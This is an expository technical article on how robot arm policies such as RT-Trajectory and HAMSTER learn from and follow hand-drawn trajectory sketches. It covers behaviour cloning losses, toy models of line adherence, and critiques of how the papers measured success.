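# Whether robot policies treat drawn trajectory sketches as binding constraints or loose hints

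## What would it mean for a drawn path to bind a robot?

Much recent work on robot arms gives the robot instructions in sentences, such as "pick up the can", but a smaller family of systems uses drawings. The user draws a curve across a photograph of the scene from the robot's camera, and the control software treats the curve as a description of where the gripper should travel. This curve, called a trajectory sketch, often has small marks showing where the gripper should close on an object and where it should let go. Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) presented RT-Trajectory, a system that controls an arm from such sketches, in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*. *LineRides* (2026), a paper on bicycle robots, credits them with proposing the idea first.

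Gu and colleagues write that their policy "makes its best effort" to follow the sketch. They add that a user might want stricter enforcement in some regions, such as near fragile objects, but leave that to future work. So the sketch influences the robot, but it is unclear how far it binds the robot.

Suppose a glass vase stands on a table between a cup and a mat. The user draws a curve from the cup, around the far side of the vase, to the mat. The robot arm then moves the cup to the mat without knocking over the vase. The final positions of the objects don't show whether the arm went around the far side. Even if the user saw it do so, they wouldn't know whether it would have taken that route without the drawing.

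### Policies and demonstrations

A robot's policy is the function that takes sensor readings and an instruction and returns the next movement of the end-effector, the device at the tip of the arm, which in these systems is a gripper. The policy works in a loop, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step: sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into commands, and new observations inform the next choice. Some policies choose one small movement per turn. Others produce a short run of movements, carry out the beginning of it and then start again from a fresh image. Neither kind has to settle the whole route in advance. The executed path, the route the gripper actually takes, results from many small choices, and any of them can take the gripper off the drawn line.

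Engineers seldom write such a policy by hand. They collect demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert, usually a person steering the arm, carrying out a task. For manipulation, a demonstration can contain camera images, the robot's state and the commands issued, according to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026). Imitation learning methods turn these recordings into a policy. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe as a regression problem in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The data are pairs (x, u), where x is the situation the demonstrator faced and u is the action the demonstrator took. The engineers choose a function π with adjustable parameters and a loss, such as the mean squared error, that measures how far π(x) is from u. They then adjust the parameters to minimise the loss over the recordings. Gu and colleagues trained RT-Trajectory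 by behaviour cloning, with the sketch as part of x.

Behaviour cloning copies what people did without access to their reasons. Gammelli and colleagues consider deciding which aspects of an expert's behaviour to imitate a central challenge. A recording of someone carrying a cup around a vase looks the same whether they chose that side to protect the vase or because the controls were more comfortable to move that way.

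The method also has a well-known weakness called covariate shift. Small errors accumulate until the robot is in situations that the demonstrators rarely or never met, where its predictions are poor. A drawn detour may pass through places with few recordings, so a policy that follows ordinary lines well could still follow the detour badly.

### Endpoint and route

A sketch's endpoints are the places where it starts, ends, or marks a grasp or a release. Its route is everything between them. In the example, the endpoints are the cup and the mat, and the swing around the vase is part of the route.

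Robotics has a formal version of this distinction. *ReKep* (2024), which treats a manipulation task as an optimisation problem, divides the task into stages. Each stage has sub-goal constraints, which must hold when the stage ends, and path constraints, which must hold in every state within it. In the paper's tea-pouring example, the spout must be above the cup by the time the arm finishes moving the pot into place, and the pot must stay upright throughout the move so that the tea doesn't spill.

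Gu and colleagues classify instructions by whether they specify too little or too much, and by whether they concern only the end state or every state on the way. The sentence "put the cup on the mat" leaves the route open and only loosely specifies the endpoint, since many final positions satisfy it. A sentence can describe a route, but the shape of a motion is hard to put into words. A goal image, a picture of the finished scene, over-specifies the endpoint. It fixes where the cup should stand, along with the background and whatever else is in the frame, but not how the cup gets there. A full video of somebody doing the job over-specifies the entire course, and policies have trouble learning from input of that size. Gu and colleagues place the sketch between these extremes. It gives the shape of the motion, but coarsely enough that the policy still has to interpret it in light of what the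 camera shows.

These axes describe how much an instruction contains, not how much of it the robot carries out. A policy could receive a complete video of the far-side detour and still pass the vase on the near side before putting the cup on the mat.

### Constraint, preference and hint

Automated planning has long had terms for the difference between binding and advisory requirements. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended a language for describing planning problems so that users could separately mark goals and conditions on the course of the plan as strong or soft. How strict a requirement is therefore doesn't depend on whether it concerns the endpoint or the route, so a robot might treat the end of a drawn line as binding and its middle as advice.

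Let d(t) stand for the distance, at time t, between the gripper and the nearest point of the drawn line. (There are several ways to measure departure from a line, and the choice matters, but the simplest will do for definitions.)

The line is a **constraint** if the robot must keep d(t) ≤ ε at every moment, for some stated tolerance ε, and must stop if it cannot. Controllers of this type exist. In *Obstacle Avoidance in Dynamic Environments via Tunnel-following MPC* (2023), a reference point advances along a path and the robot must stay within a fixed radius of it. The advancing point is needed because an arm that never leaves the cup also satisfies the inequality, with d(t) = 0 throughout. *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) applies a related idea to arms, confining the predicted motion to a corridor around a path.

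The line is a **preference** if the robot incurs a penalty for distance from it that other penalties can outweigh. The robot then minimises C + λD, where C covers its other aims, D is the average of d(t), and λ is a fixed weight. Contouring control, the method behind *MR-MPCC* (2026), is an example from robot arms. It penalises both straying sideways from the path and lagging along it.

Some invented numbers show how a preference behaves. Suppose the drawn curve is 80 centimetres long. A path on the same side but closer to the vase is 70 centimetres long and lies on average 3 centimetres from the curve. A path on the near side is 65 centimetres long and lies on average 15 centimetres from it. If C is the length in centimetres, the totals for the three paths are 80, 70 + 3λ and 65 + 15λ. With λ below about 0.4, the near-side path has the lowest total, and the drawn detour has no effect on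 which side the arm takes. Between about 0.4 and 3.3, the arm goes around the far side but cuts the corner. It traces the curve only above 3.3. The vase blocks any path between the two sides, so the route switches abruptly from one side to the other when λ passes about 0.4.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) analyses the same gap between constraints and fixed penalties in deep learning generally. Its smallest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the requirement with a penalty, c · sin x, cannot produce this solution for any weight c. If c is below 1, the minimum lies at π/2, which violates the requirement, and if c is above 1, it lies at 0, which over-satisfies the requirement and makes the objective much worse than necessary.

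Ramirez and colleagues also make the more practical point that a weight such as "λ = 1" means little by itself, whereas a stated level such as "within two centimetres of the line" is a claim that somebody can check. They accept penalties for soft preferences, but object to using them for requirements that nobody meant to be negotiable.

The line is a **hint** if its only effect is to change the probabilities of the policy's actions. Such a policy assigns probability π(a | o, s) to each action a, where o is what the robot observes and s is the sketch. Changing the sketch changes these probabilities, but no part of the running system computes d(t), penalizes it, or stops the arm when it grows. A hint can still have a strong effect. If nearly all the probability falls on actions that keep to the line, the arm will keep to it trial after trial, and an observer could easily mistake the hint for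 a constraint.

Some real systems fall between hint and preference. *AnyUser* (2026) describes a system that turns sketches into commands for domestic robots. Its training loss includes, at a weight of 0.05, a penalty for mismatch between the sketched path and a simulation of the predicted movements. The sketch therefore acts as a preference during training. Once training ends, the penalty no longer applies, and the network's output simply depends on the sketch, though perhaps more closely than it would have without the penalty. *RoboPrompt* (2026) is hard to classify for a different reason. One model drafts movements from a drawn trace, and an existing policy then reworks the draft, with a parameter that sets the balance between the two. The parameter rises each time the robot replans, so the drawing has less influence as the motion goes on. A user who drew the path to avoid a vase halfway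 along might not choose that schedule.

### When the line conflicts with something else

In an easy scene, the arm follows the drawn line whether the policy treats it as a constraint, a preference or a strong hint. The three lead to different behavior only when following the line conflicts with something else.

| Situation | Constraint | Preference | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line runs through the vase | The arm hits the vase, or stops if it also has a rule against collisions and no clear path lies within the tolerance | The arm leaves the line and rejoins it, provided that a collision costs more than the departure | Depends on the demonstrations; the arm may go around, with no guarantee |
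| The line misses the cup's handle by 3 cm | The gripper misses too, unless the tolerance is at least 3 cm | The gripper moves to the handle if the grasp is worth the departure | The gripper probably moves to the handle, if demonstrators always grasped there |
| The near side of the vase is shorter | Far side, as drawn | Whichever side has the lower total cost | Depends on how closely curves and detours went together in training |

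The row about the vase shows that strict obedience gives good results only when the drawing is good. The tunnel-following controller has no rule about obstacles. It avoids them by staying close to a reference path, which works only if the path is clear of them. The corridor controller for arms also starts from a collision-free path. A hand-drawn line on a flat photograph comes with no check for collisions.

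Treating a sketch as a loose hint helps when the line is badly drawn. People draw imprecisely, and a robot that reproduced every slip would often fail at its task. Gu and colleagues present the coarseness of sketches as a strength for roughly this reason, since it leaves the policy room to adapt to the scene. But that room can also let the policy depart from a carefully drawn path. The sketch doesn't show whether a bend was meant to protect a vase or came from an unsteady hand.

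The hint column is also the least definite of the three. With a tolerance or a set of weights, one can work out beforehand what the arm should do, but with a hint that depends on what the training data contained and how the network generalised from it. In practice, finding out means running the robot and measuring.

### Side effects on the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses almost the same example. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a room holds many things a robot might disrupt, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every disruption. A drawn detour seems to avoid this problem, because the user only has to show a route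 that stays clear of the vase, without naming it or explaining what is wrong with breaking it.

That works only if the arm takes the route, and a success rate doesn't show whether it did. A cup that reaches the mat by the near side and brushes the vase on the way still counts as a success. Success may not even show that the robot used the endpoints it received. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports that, under one way of feeding planned waypoints to a robot policy, erasing their endpoints did not lower the success rate.

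## How does a policy learn to read a drawn path?

Gu and colleagues trained RT-Trajectory on about 73,000 demonstrations from the dataset behind *RT-1* (2022), a policy that takes its instructions as sentences. The demonstrations cover eight skills, such as opening a drawer or moving one object near another. They came without drawings, so a program sketched the path the gripper had taken in each one. These sketches are hindsight labels, meaning that they describe motions that have already happened.

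### From a recording to a sketch

The robot's own sensors give the position of the gripper's centre in three dimensions at each time step. To place that position on the camera image, the program needs to know where the camera sits relative to the robot and how its lens maps the world onto pixels. Let X and Y be the gripper's sideways and vertical position as seen from the camera, and Z its distance in front of the camera. In the standard pinhole model, the gripper then appears at the pixel

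u = f · X/Z + c₁, v = f · Y/Z + c₂

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image. (Dividing by Z loses the depth, so a flat curve fits many different motions.) The method assumes that the camera and the robot's base stay still throughout the recording. Otherwise one image couldn't hold the whole path.

The program joins the pixels of neighbouring time steps with straight segments on a blank image, and colours the line to show direction and speed. The red value at step t is (t + 1)/T, where T is the number of steps in the recording, so red increases in the direction of travel. It changes more per pixel where the gripper moved slowly. In the 2.5D version of the sketch, the green value gives the gripper's height, scaled from 0 at the lowest point to 1 at the highest.

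Circles mark grasps and releases. The program detects these events by comparing how far the controller commanded the gripper to close with how far it actually closed. If the fingers stop short, they have probably met an object. The program draws a green circle where the grasp begins and a blue one where it ends.

A person using the trained policy draws the same kind of sketch by hand. They drag a mouse across the robot's first camera image and click to add the circles. They can also set the height at a few points, and the software interpolates the height between them.

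### The network

RT-Trajectory keeps most of RT-1's network, which takes the last six camera images, each 300 by 300 pixels, and condenses each into eight vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns the resulting 48 vectors into the next action. Gu and colleagues add the sketch to each image as extra colour channels, so each pixel contains both the colours of the scene and whatever the sketch shows there. The sketch is the same for all six images because it covers the whole motion. The network receives no separate signal for how far along the line the gripper has moved, so it has to infer this from the images.

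Gu and colleagues also removed the layers that fed language instructions into RT-1, so the sketch is the only instruction. If there are several items on a table, the camera images don't show which one to move or where to put it, so the network can't predict the demonstrator's actions without using at least the endpoints of the sketch.

The weights on the new channels start at zero, so the sketch has no effect on the output at the beginning of training. How much influence it gains depends heavily on what the loss measures, because the policy learns to use the sketch only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

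### The loss

RT-Trajectory learns by behaviour cloning. For a recording with sketch s, camera images x and actions a, the training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(aₜ | xₜ₋₅, …, xₜ, s)

where the sum runs over all time steps of all recordings. (Gu and colleagues write of "minimizing the log-likelihood", but they must mean the negative log-likelihood, as here.) As in *RT-1*, each dimension of the action falls into one of 256 equal bins, and the loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the bin the demonstrator's action fell in.

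This formula doesn't include d(t), the distance between gripper and line. That distance would be hard to include because the policy doesn't move the arm during training. It predicts one action at a time using images from someone else's motion, so it has no executed path to compare with the line. The loss also doesn't measure distance between actions. For a given probability on the correct bin, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is on the next bin or at the far end of the range.

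Gu and colleagues deliberately left the distance out. In the conference version of their paper, they contrast RT-Trajectory with classical trajectory tracking, which treats the reference path as a preference and can do badly when that path is inaccurate.

In the training data, the demonstrated motion lies exactly on the sketch because the sketch is drawn from that motion. A policy that copied every demonstration perfectly would also follow every training sketch perfectly, and the same actions would minimize a penalty on distance from the sketch. It may therefore seem that the policy should learn to follow the line without such a penalty.

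But because the sketch and the recorded motion always agree, the policy can't learn from this data what to do when following the line conflicts with making a sensible motion. Gu and colleagues assume that all the recordings are successful demonstrations. No hindsight label misses the handle of a cup that the gripper then grasps, or runs through a vase that the arm then avoids, so the policy doesn't encounter a sketch that conflicts with the scene until a user draws one.

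### A toy dataset in which every route is direct

In a caption, Gu and colleagues contrast the winding patterns they drew for one test with the "direct paths" in their training data.

Put a cup at one end of a table and several mats at the other. In every recording, the demonstrator carries the cup in a straight line to one of the mats. Let m be the distance by which the drawn line bulges sideways at its midpoint, and let y be how far to the side the gripper passes. Now consider policies that all read the end of the line correctly but differ in how they treat the middle:

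y = w · m

A policy with w = 1 traces the line, while one with w = 0 finds the line's endpoint and goes straight there. In the recordings, m is always 0, so y is 0 for every value of w. Policies with different values of w therefore all fit the data perfectly, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Suppose a user then draws a 20-centimetre bulge around a vase, and the arm needs 12 centimetres to clear it. The policy moves the arm out by 20w centimetres, so the arm hits the vase if w is below 0.6. Nothing in the training data favoured a w above 0.6 over one below it.

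Real demonstrators don't move in straight lines, and their wobbles show up in the hindsight labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace RT-Trajectory's loss with the mean squared error in y, which is (1 − w)² times the average of m². If the bulge m is typically 1 centimetre to either side, that average is 1. If one recording in a hundred swings out by 20 centimetres, the average rises to about 5.

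| Recordings | Error if w = 1 | Error if w = 0.5 | Error if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perfectly straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wobbles of about 1 cm | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The same, with 1% detours of 20 cm | 0 | 1.25 | 5 |

If the training paths contain only wobbles, tracing the line is still the best policy, but only by a small margin. A policy that ignores the middle of the line is off by about a centimetre, a small error compared with picking the wrong mat, for example. Adding a few real detours makes the error from ignoring the middle much larger. A network also doesn't have to use the same w for every bulge. It could learn to copy one-centimetre bulges, which appear thousands of times in training, and still do something unpredictable with a 20-centimetre one.

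The toy example leaves out two things that affect how closely a real network follows the line, in opposite directions. RT-Trajectory's image layers apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, so a network that learns to detect the end of a line can also detect its middle. This may help explain why Gu and colleagues' policy could trace some winding patterns even though its training paths were direct. But the policy's six-image history also shows which way the arm has been moving. Once the arm is on a curve, its recent motion predicts much of its next action without the line. A policy that relies on this shows the "copycat" behaviour that *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* lists among the known failures of behaviour cloning. For such a policy, the line would matter most where a detour leaves the usual route, which is also where an error would send the arm to the wrong side of the vase.

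### When the scene already predicts the route

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, give a more general argument of this kind for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on models trained on images and text. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain one quantity is once others are known. The lowest loss that behaviour cloning can reach is the entropy of the action a given everything the policy receives. With an image v and a sentence ℓ, that is H(a | v, ℓ). Without the sentence it is H(a | v). The sentence can't reduce the uncertainty about the action by more than the uncertainty about the sentence itself, so

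0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If images of a drawer almost always come with an instruction to open or close it, the term on the right of the inequality is small. A policy that ignores the instruction then has nearly the lowest possible loss. Xu and colleagues add that training tends to settle on this simpler policy, but the inequality doesn't prove that claim about how networks learn.

Applied to a whole sketch, the argument is weak, since an image of a table with several objects on it doesn't determine where the line will end. It has more force for the middle of the line. Let e stand for the endpoints and m for the whole route between them. The same steps give

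H(a | v, e) − H(a | v, e, m) ≤ H(m | v, e)

So if the scene and the endpoints almost determine the route, the policy loses almost nothing by ignoring the path drawn between the endpoints. In the extreme case of the straight-line dataset, the right-hand side is zero.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on images alone and another on images and written instructions, then compared them on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. In three of LIBERO's four suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the image-only policy succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92% to 98.8% for the policy given instructions. In the fourth suite, the same arrangement of objects goes with several tasks, and the image-only policy succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the policy given instructions.

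The full policy's score in that last suite shows that it learned to use its instructions through ordinary imitation. It did so because the data paired one scene with different instructions and different motions. For sketches, the equivalent would be recordings of different routes between the same endpoints in the same scene. RT-Trajectory's data vary the endpoints a great deal, since 337 of the 542 tasks consist of moving one object near another, but none of the eight skills specifies a route.

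Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of policy on two large collections of real recordings, citing the RT-1 paper for one of them. The image-only policy had a loss of 0.13, about 60% higher than the full policy's 0.08, so the instructions did help to predict the actions, although the paper calls the two losses comparable. In large and varied datasets, the instruction is rarely useless for predicting actions, and the middle of a drawn line probably rarely is either.

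A sketch also has an advantage over a sentence because it describes each stretch of the motion, while in most robot datasets a single sentence covers the whole recording. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether adding similar detail in words helps. They kept the same demonstrations but gave each segment its own description of how the robot moved. The robot's actions then followed the direction given in a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% after training with the original sentences, where chance was 50%. So more detailed labels can make a policy respond to instructions about how to move, even without new motions to learn from. However, the improvement didn't carry over to demanding or unfamiliar instructions, and a large detour may well be unfamiliar to a policy trained on direct paths.

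### HAMSTER's planner and executor

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. The planner, a vision-language model, takes a camera image and a sentence and outputs text listing the points of a path in the image and where the gripper should open and close. A program draws this path on the image, with a colour gradient for time and circles for the gripper actions. The executor, a smaller policy that also uses depth cameras, turns the marked image into movement. The planner runs only once or a few times per task.

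The two models train separately. The planner learns from hundreds of thousands of simulated paths, real recordings from other robots and general questions about images. It never trains on data from the place where the robot will work. The executor learns from just 320 recordings made on the robot itself, with hindsight labels in place of the planner's output. Its loss has the same form as RT-Trajectory's:

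L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | r, o, z, p)

Here r is the state of the robot's joints and gripper, o the images and depth data, z the sentence and p the path. Again there is no term for distance from the path. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the executor could learn its tasks without the path and that nothing explicitly constrains it to follow the path closely. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* makes the same point about its own planner and executor, and adds that the executor is especially likely to ignore its target if each training scene has only one target.

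HAMSTER's executor learns from recordings with little variety in routes. In most of the 220 pick-and-place recordings, the bowls stood near the robot's base and the objects were nearer the camera, so the gripper usually carried things in roughly the same direction. The other 100 recordings show it pressing buttons and knocking things over.

Li and colleagues tried two existing policies as executors, RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor. They removed the sentence describing the task from RVT-2's input and, on the real robot, simplified it for 3D Diffuser Actor, partly "to encourage following the trajectory more closely". This should increase the path's influence, because an executor without that sentence has to get more of the task from the path. It still observes the scene, though, which makes the middle of the path redundant.

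RVT-2 is also limited by learning from keyframes, which are selected moments of a recording, such as when the gripper opens or closes. Li and colleagues added some frames from the motion in between, but if a bend in the path falls entirely between two keyframes, the loss still doesn't measure whether the policy follows it.

### What happens to a small detour

Before training the planner, Li and colleagues simplified its paths with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, because a recording can contain more than a hundred points. The algorithm draws a straight line from the first point to the last and finds the point on the path farthest from that line. If the distance is within a set tolerance, the algorithm deletes every point between the two ends. If not, it keeps the farthest point and repeats the procedure on the two parts of the path that this point separates. Li and colleagues set the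 tolerance at 0.05 of the image's width, which left about two to five points for a short task.

If the image shows a strip of table one metre wide, the tolerance is 5 centimetres, ignoring perspective. When a demonstrator swings 4 centimetres to the side to avoid a wine glass, the planner's training path omits the swing and runs straight past the glass or through it. A swing of 20 centimetres is kept, but perhaps only as a single corner.

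The simplified path also tends to pass closer to the obstacle than the original. The algorithm keeps points on the curve and joins them with straight lines. Where the curve bends around a vase, those lines cut across the inside of the bend and can come up to 5 centimetres nearer to the vase. If the demonstrator left a gap of 4 centimetres, the planner's training path can touch the vase.

Simplifying a path always keeps the points where the gripper opens and closes. Li and colleagues think simplification helps because the planner has fewer points to produce and can therefore place the grasp and release more accurately. They compared simplified paths with paths of 20 evenly spaced points on one simulated task, closing a jar. A planner with 3 billion parameters did much better with the simplified paths. The 13-billion-parameter version, which they used on the real robot, did well with both,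 so it might have worked with more detailed routes.

Because the planner makes mistakes, Li and colleagues prepared HAMSTER's executor for them by adding a little random noise to the points of each training path before drawing it. They left the recorded actions unchanged. Unlike RT-Trajectory, HAMSTER's executor therefore trains on lines that disagree slightly with the motion. Where they disagree, the loss is lowest when the executor leaves the line and does what the demonstrator did.

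At a grasp this is useful. The executor can see the cup, so it can learn to reach for the cup when the line ends slightly to one side of it. In the middle of a route there is often no object to correct towards, and the best guess is somewhere between the drawn line and the usual route. In the toy example, if the bulges in the demonstrations have variance σ² and the noise has variance s², the value of w with the lowest expected error is

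w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

If the wobbles and noise are 1 centimetre each, w is 0.5, so the best policy of this type follows a drawn bulge only halfway. If large detours make up 1% of the data, w rises to about 0.83. These figures treat the middle of the line as a single point. If many neighbouring points each have their own noise, a network can average some of it away and rely on the line more. It can also learn to follow large bends, which noise is unlikely to produce, while smoothing out small ones.

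Li and colleagues give the noise as N(0, 0.01) but don't say whether 0.01 is the variance or the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.01 would mean noise of about 1 centimetre on the metre-wide table, which fits their description of it as small. A variance of 0.01 would mean noise of about 10 centimetres, and w for the ordinary wobbles would fall to about 0.01.

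## What do RT-Trajectory's own experiments show about following the line?

In 2023, Gu and colleagues tested RT-Trajectory on seven skills that were not among the eight in its training data. In each test scene, the robot worked from a hand-drawn sketch.

| Skill | Scenes | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Place fruit | 12 | Put a piece of fruit into a container |
| Restock drawer | 12 | Put a snack in a chosen position in a drawer |
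| Swivel chair | 10 | Turn an office chair by pushing it |
| Pick from chair | 8 | Pick up an object from a chair |
| Upright and move | 6 | Stand an object up and move it near another |
| Move within drawer | 6 | Move one object near another inside a drawer |
| Fold towel | 4 | Move one corner of a towel to another |

The policy with flat sketches succeeded in 50% of trials, and the policy with 2.5D sketches in 67%. Three policies without sketches did much worse. RT-1, which learned from the same recordings but takes sentences instead of sketches, succeeded in 17%. RT-2, which takes sentences too but also learned from internet data, succeeded in 11%. A version of RT-1 that takes a goal image succeeded in 26%.

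RT-Trajectory reports 64 trials per policy, but the trials across its scenes add up to 58, and the two sketch policies' success rates match 29 and 39 successes out of 58. With that many trials, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points. The sketch policies' lead over the other policies is too large to be explained by chance.

A trial counted as a success if the robot did what the right-hand column describes, whatever route it took. The chair task is a partial exception because the task is the push itself. A gripper that strayed far from the line would probably have missed the chair or pushed it the wrong way.

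The comparison with the other policies doesn't isolate the effect of the route either. Sketches also specify endpoints more exactly than sentences do, so a policy that read only the endpoints of each sketch might have beaten all three baselines. Replacing the curve between the endpoints with a straight line could test this, but Gu and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Choosing the test drawings

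Before the main test, Gu and colleagues searched for a drawing that worked in each scene. They tried different sketches on a separate 2.5D policy, which they left out of the final results, within a limited number of trials. They kept the first sketch that led to a success, or the last one if every attempt failed. They then gave these saved sketches to the policies they scored, which were trained with the same method but different random seeds (numbers that determine things like a network's starting weights).

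The 67% comes from drawings that, wherever the search succeeded, had already worked on a policy nearly identical to the one being tested, so it doesn't measure how well the robot does with a line someone has just drawn.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of all drawings are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are poor and succeed 10% of the time. A user's first drawing then succeeds 45% of the time. Among drawings that have succeeded once, eight in nine are good, so a saved drawing succeeds about 72% of the time on a second policy that responds to drawings in the same way. The higher measured rate comes entirely from the search for a working drawing.

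The search also makes the success rate a weaker measure of adherence, because it selects drawings by what the arm did and not by what they show. For example, if a policy tends to carry objects lower than the line, the first sketch may fail, and the user then draws a higher one that succeeds and goes into the test. Policies trained on the same recordings probably share the tendency, so the higher drawing works for them too. The success rate can then be high even though the arm always travels below the line.

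The baselines had no equivalent advantage. Gu and colleagues don't describe searching for instructions that worked well on RT-1 or RT-2. The goal-image policy received the last camera frame of the episode that had produced the saved sketch, so in scenes where every attempt had failed, its goal image showed a failure. Gu and colleagues don't report how many such scenes there were, but they mention that the tested policies sometimes succeeded in them. The flat-sketch policy was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen its drawings using a 2.5D policy.

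A smaller experiment gives some idea of how well the policy works with untuned sketches. Gu and colleagues filmed 32 first-person videos of a person picking things up, opening drawers or folding a towel. They tracked the hand to turn each video into a sketch, and they don't report searching for better sketches. The 2.5D policy succeeded with all 18 picking sketches, nine of the ten drawer sketches and three of the four towel sketches. This is good evidence that a sketch can work without trial and error, although the training data already included picking and opening drawers.

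The lines from the videos were also more "squiggly" than the ones in training. The arm may have traced the squiggles or smoothed them out, and either would have produced the same success rates.

### Distances to the training paths

RT-Trajectory did measure distances between paths, but the purpose was to find out how new the test motions were. It compared paths the robot had executed in the main test with every path in the training data, and looked at the ten nearest training paths for each. It used the discrete Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let two walkers traverse the two paths in order.

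The distances were generally larger for the unseen skills than for closing the top drawer, a training skill. Some new tasks still had close matches, such as putting fruit into a tall bowl, which could look much like moving one object near another. Even then, the gripper often closed at a different height than in the matching recordings, and an error of a few centimetres is enough to make a pick fail.

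An executed path unlike any in training suggests that the policy wasn't just replaying a recording, but it is weak evidence that the policy followed the line. The analysis is based only on where the arm went, so a path can count as new either because it followed an unusual sketch or because it strayed from an ordinary one.

RT-Trajectory does not report how far the executed path strays from the sketch. Gu and colleagues seem to have had everything they needed to measure this, since the robot records its gripper's position and the program that makes hindsight labels could have drawn each executed path on the same image as the user's sketch. They describe the policy as "able to follow the desired trajectories closely" in a caption to a few example paths, but give no number. Their project page has videos with the sketch laid over them, so viewers can judge the closeness by eye.

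The ICLR 2024 version adds material to the 2023 preprint, including the videos of people opening drawers, but no figure for how closely the robot followed the line.

### Later papers by some of the same researchers

Several of the researchers later measured how precisely a robot carries out a different kind of drawing. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gave a robot a sketch of the finished scene instead of a path, and measured how many pixels separated the objects' final positions from the intended ones. For moving one object near another, the error averaged 3.5 pixels, compared with 5.4 for RT-1. This measures adherence only to where the objects end up.

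Sundaresan and colleagues also tested whether other people's drawings worked. Six people traced 30 sketches from five goal images, and 22 raters judged how well the robot's results matched them. The ratings were about as high as those for the researchers' own sketches. RT-Trajectory's main test did not include a similar check.

Nasiriany, Kirmani and colleagues (2024) dropped the route in *RT-Affordance*. Their policy receives a sentence and outlines of the gripper at key moments, such as a grasp, a release and the end of the task. They regard trajectory sketches as over-specified and hard to learn from, though they also point out that a line doesn't show how to orient the gripper. When people supplied the outlines, the policy succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts to grasp unfamiliar kinds of objects. They call it "faithful" to those outlines but, again, don't report how far the gripper strayed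 from them. For somebody who wants to protect a vase, the outlines are less useful than a line because they don't show the path between those moments.

The closest thing to an adherence figure comes from *Bridging Perception and Action* by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025). (Fu appears to have co-written RT-Trajectory.) Their two-armed robot predicts a trace of its upcoming motion and feeds it to the policy along with other cues. They measure the average distance between points on the trace and the matching points on the path the arm took. For flat traces, this average ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the network and the training. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image, 0.12 would be 12 centimetres when the image shows a strip of table one metre wide.

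This figure can't replace the missing one because the robot made the traces itself and kept making new ones as it moved. Unlike a user's drawing, which stays fixed, each new trace predicts the motion from the arm's current position, so the average can stay low even if the arm drifts far from the first trace.

Yang and colleagues also found that training their best network to follow the traces more closely made it less robust to noisy cues. When they gave more weight in training to recordings that agreed with the traces, the network's average distance fell from 0.16 to 0.12. But when they added noise to the cues, it kept 80% of its usual success rate, down from 86% before the change.

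### Redrawing the line

The best evidence that RT-Trajectory's policy uses the route comes from individual cases. Gu and colleagues found that changing the sketch but not the scene changed the robot's behaviour "in a reproducible manner". They compare this to prompt engineering, or rewording a request to a language model until it works.

In one task, the robot had to place an apple on the top stage of a tiered stand. The first sketch failed because it was "Not high enough", according to the slides for Gu and colleagues' conference talk. They redrew the line with a higher peak, and the robot succeeded. For high places, they advise drawing a line that rises above the target and then comes down to it.

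The peak lies between the endpoints, so this case suggests that the policy responds to the middle of the line. It doesn't show how accurately the policy follows it, because the arm may have accurately followed a first line that was too low or fallen short of one that was high enough.

In the earlier toy example, the arm moves w times as far as the line bulges. If the apple has to rise 20 centimetres and w is 0.7, a 20-centimetre peak lifts it only 14 centimetres, and lifting it the full 20 takes a peak of about 29. Drawing a higher peak solves the problem whether the original peak was too low or the arm fell short of it. Telling which happened requires comparing the height of the drawn peak with the height the gripper reached.

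A user can therefore learn to steer a policy that follows lines inaccurately, as long as its errors are consistent. That may be enough for placing apples, but it is much less useful for protecting a vase, because the user learns from failed attempts, and the first may break the vase.

In the swivel chair task, the sketch seems to have overridden a habit. Gu and colleagues found that one path for pushing the chair closely resembled many recordings of moving one object near another, in which the gripper closes when it first reaches an object. The chair sketch had no grasp mark at that point, and the gripper didn't close.

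The robot did what the sketch depicts, so this looks more like the robot following the sketch than a user learning what to draw. But a grasp mark is an endpoint, so this case doesn't show whether the arm keeps to the curve. The camera image also showed a chair rather than something like a can, which alone might have kept the gripper from closing.

The winding tabletop patterns are the strongest evidence that the policy follows the line's route and not only its endpoints. The robot made motions with several turns, although the paths in its training data were direct. Neither the endpoints nor the objects on a table would lead a policy to make those turns, so they must have come from the line.

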